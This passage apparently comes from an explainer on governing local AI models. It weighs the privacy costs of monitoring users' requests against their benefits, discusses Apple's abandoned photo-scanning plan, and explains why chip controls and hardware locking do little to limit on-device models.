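Reporting users' requests would also take away the privacy that makes local models valuable. Suppose 10 million people each ask ten questions a day about their photographs, and one question in a million is part of a crime. If a monitor caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would send about 90 correct reports and 100,000 false ones every day. Somebody would have to look at the private pictures in those reports, including photos of patients' rashes and lawyers' files.

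In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs on iPhones against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before they were uploaded to iCloud. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Scanning for misuse of a vision-language model would require a target that is harder to define than a match with a known illegal image. For example, someone who asks a model about a photograph of a passport may be the passport's owner.

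Monitoring is easier to justify when an organisation owns the devices. A hospital could log the questions that staff ask a local model, store the log on its own computers and tell staff about it in advance. It could then investigate a leak without sending patients' data to an outside company. For private users, an on-screen warning that is never reported to anyone can prevent accidents with almost no loss of privacy.

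### Why chip controls hardly reach phones and laptops

Governments can restrict data-centre chips because few companies make the most advanced ones, and developers of large models buy them by the thousand. An official can ask who is buying a shipment and refuse a licence. Phones are harder to restrict this way because makers sell around a billion a year, mostly to people who will never deliberately run an AI model, and people already own billions more.

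The processors also can't easily be limited to harmless work. LFM2.5-VL-3B needs roughly 100 billion operations a second to write 20 tokens a second. Games and camera software use similar arithmetic and often need more of it. A phone with a chip too slow to run the model would also run many of those programs poorly.

Hardware locking is a more targeted idea, in which the developer encrypts a model so that only approved devices with a secure chip can run it. Casper and colleagues think it might be useful in a few special cases, but they note that it requires specialised hardware and that nobody knows whether it would be practical. A company might use it for a trial before release, lending locked phones to a few hundred testers and switching the model off at the end. The lock would protect only that encrypted copy. If the company later published unencrypted weights, or a tester extracted them,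 people could run the model on any device with enough memory.
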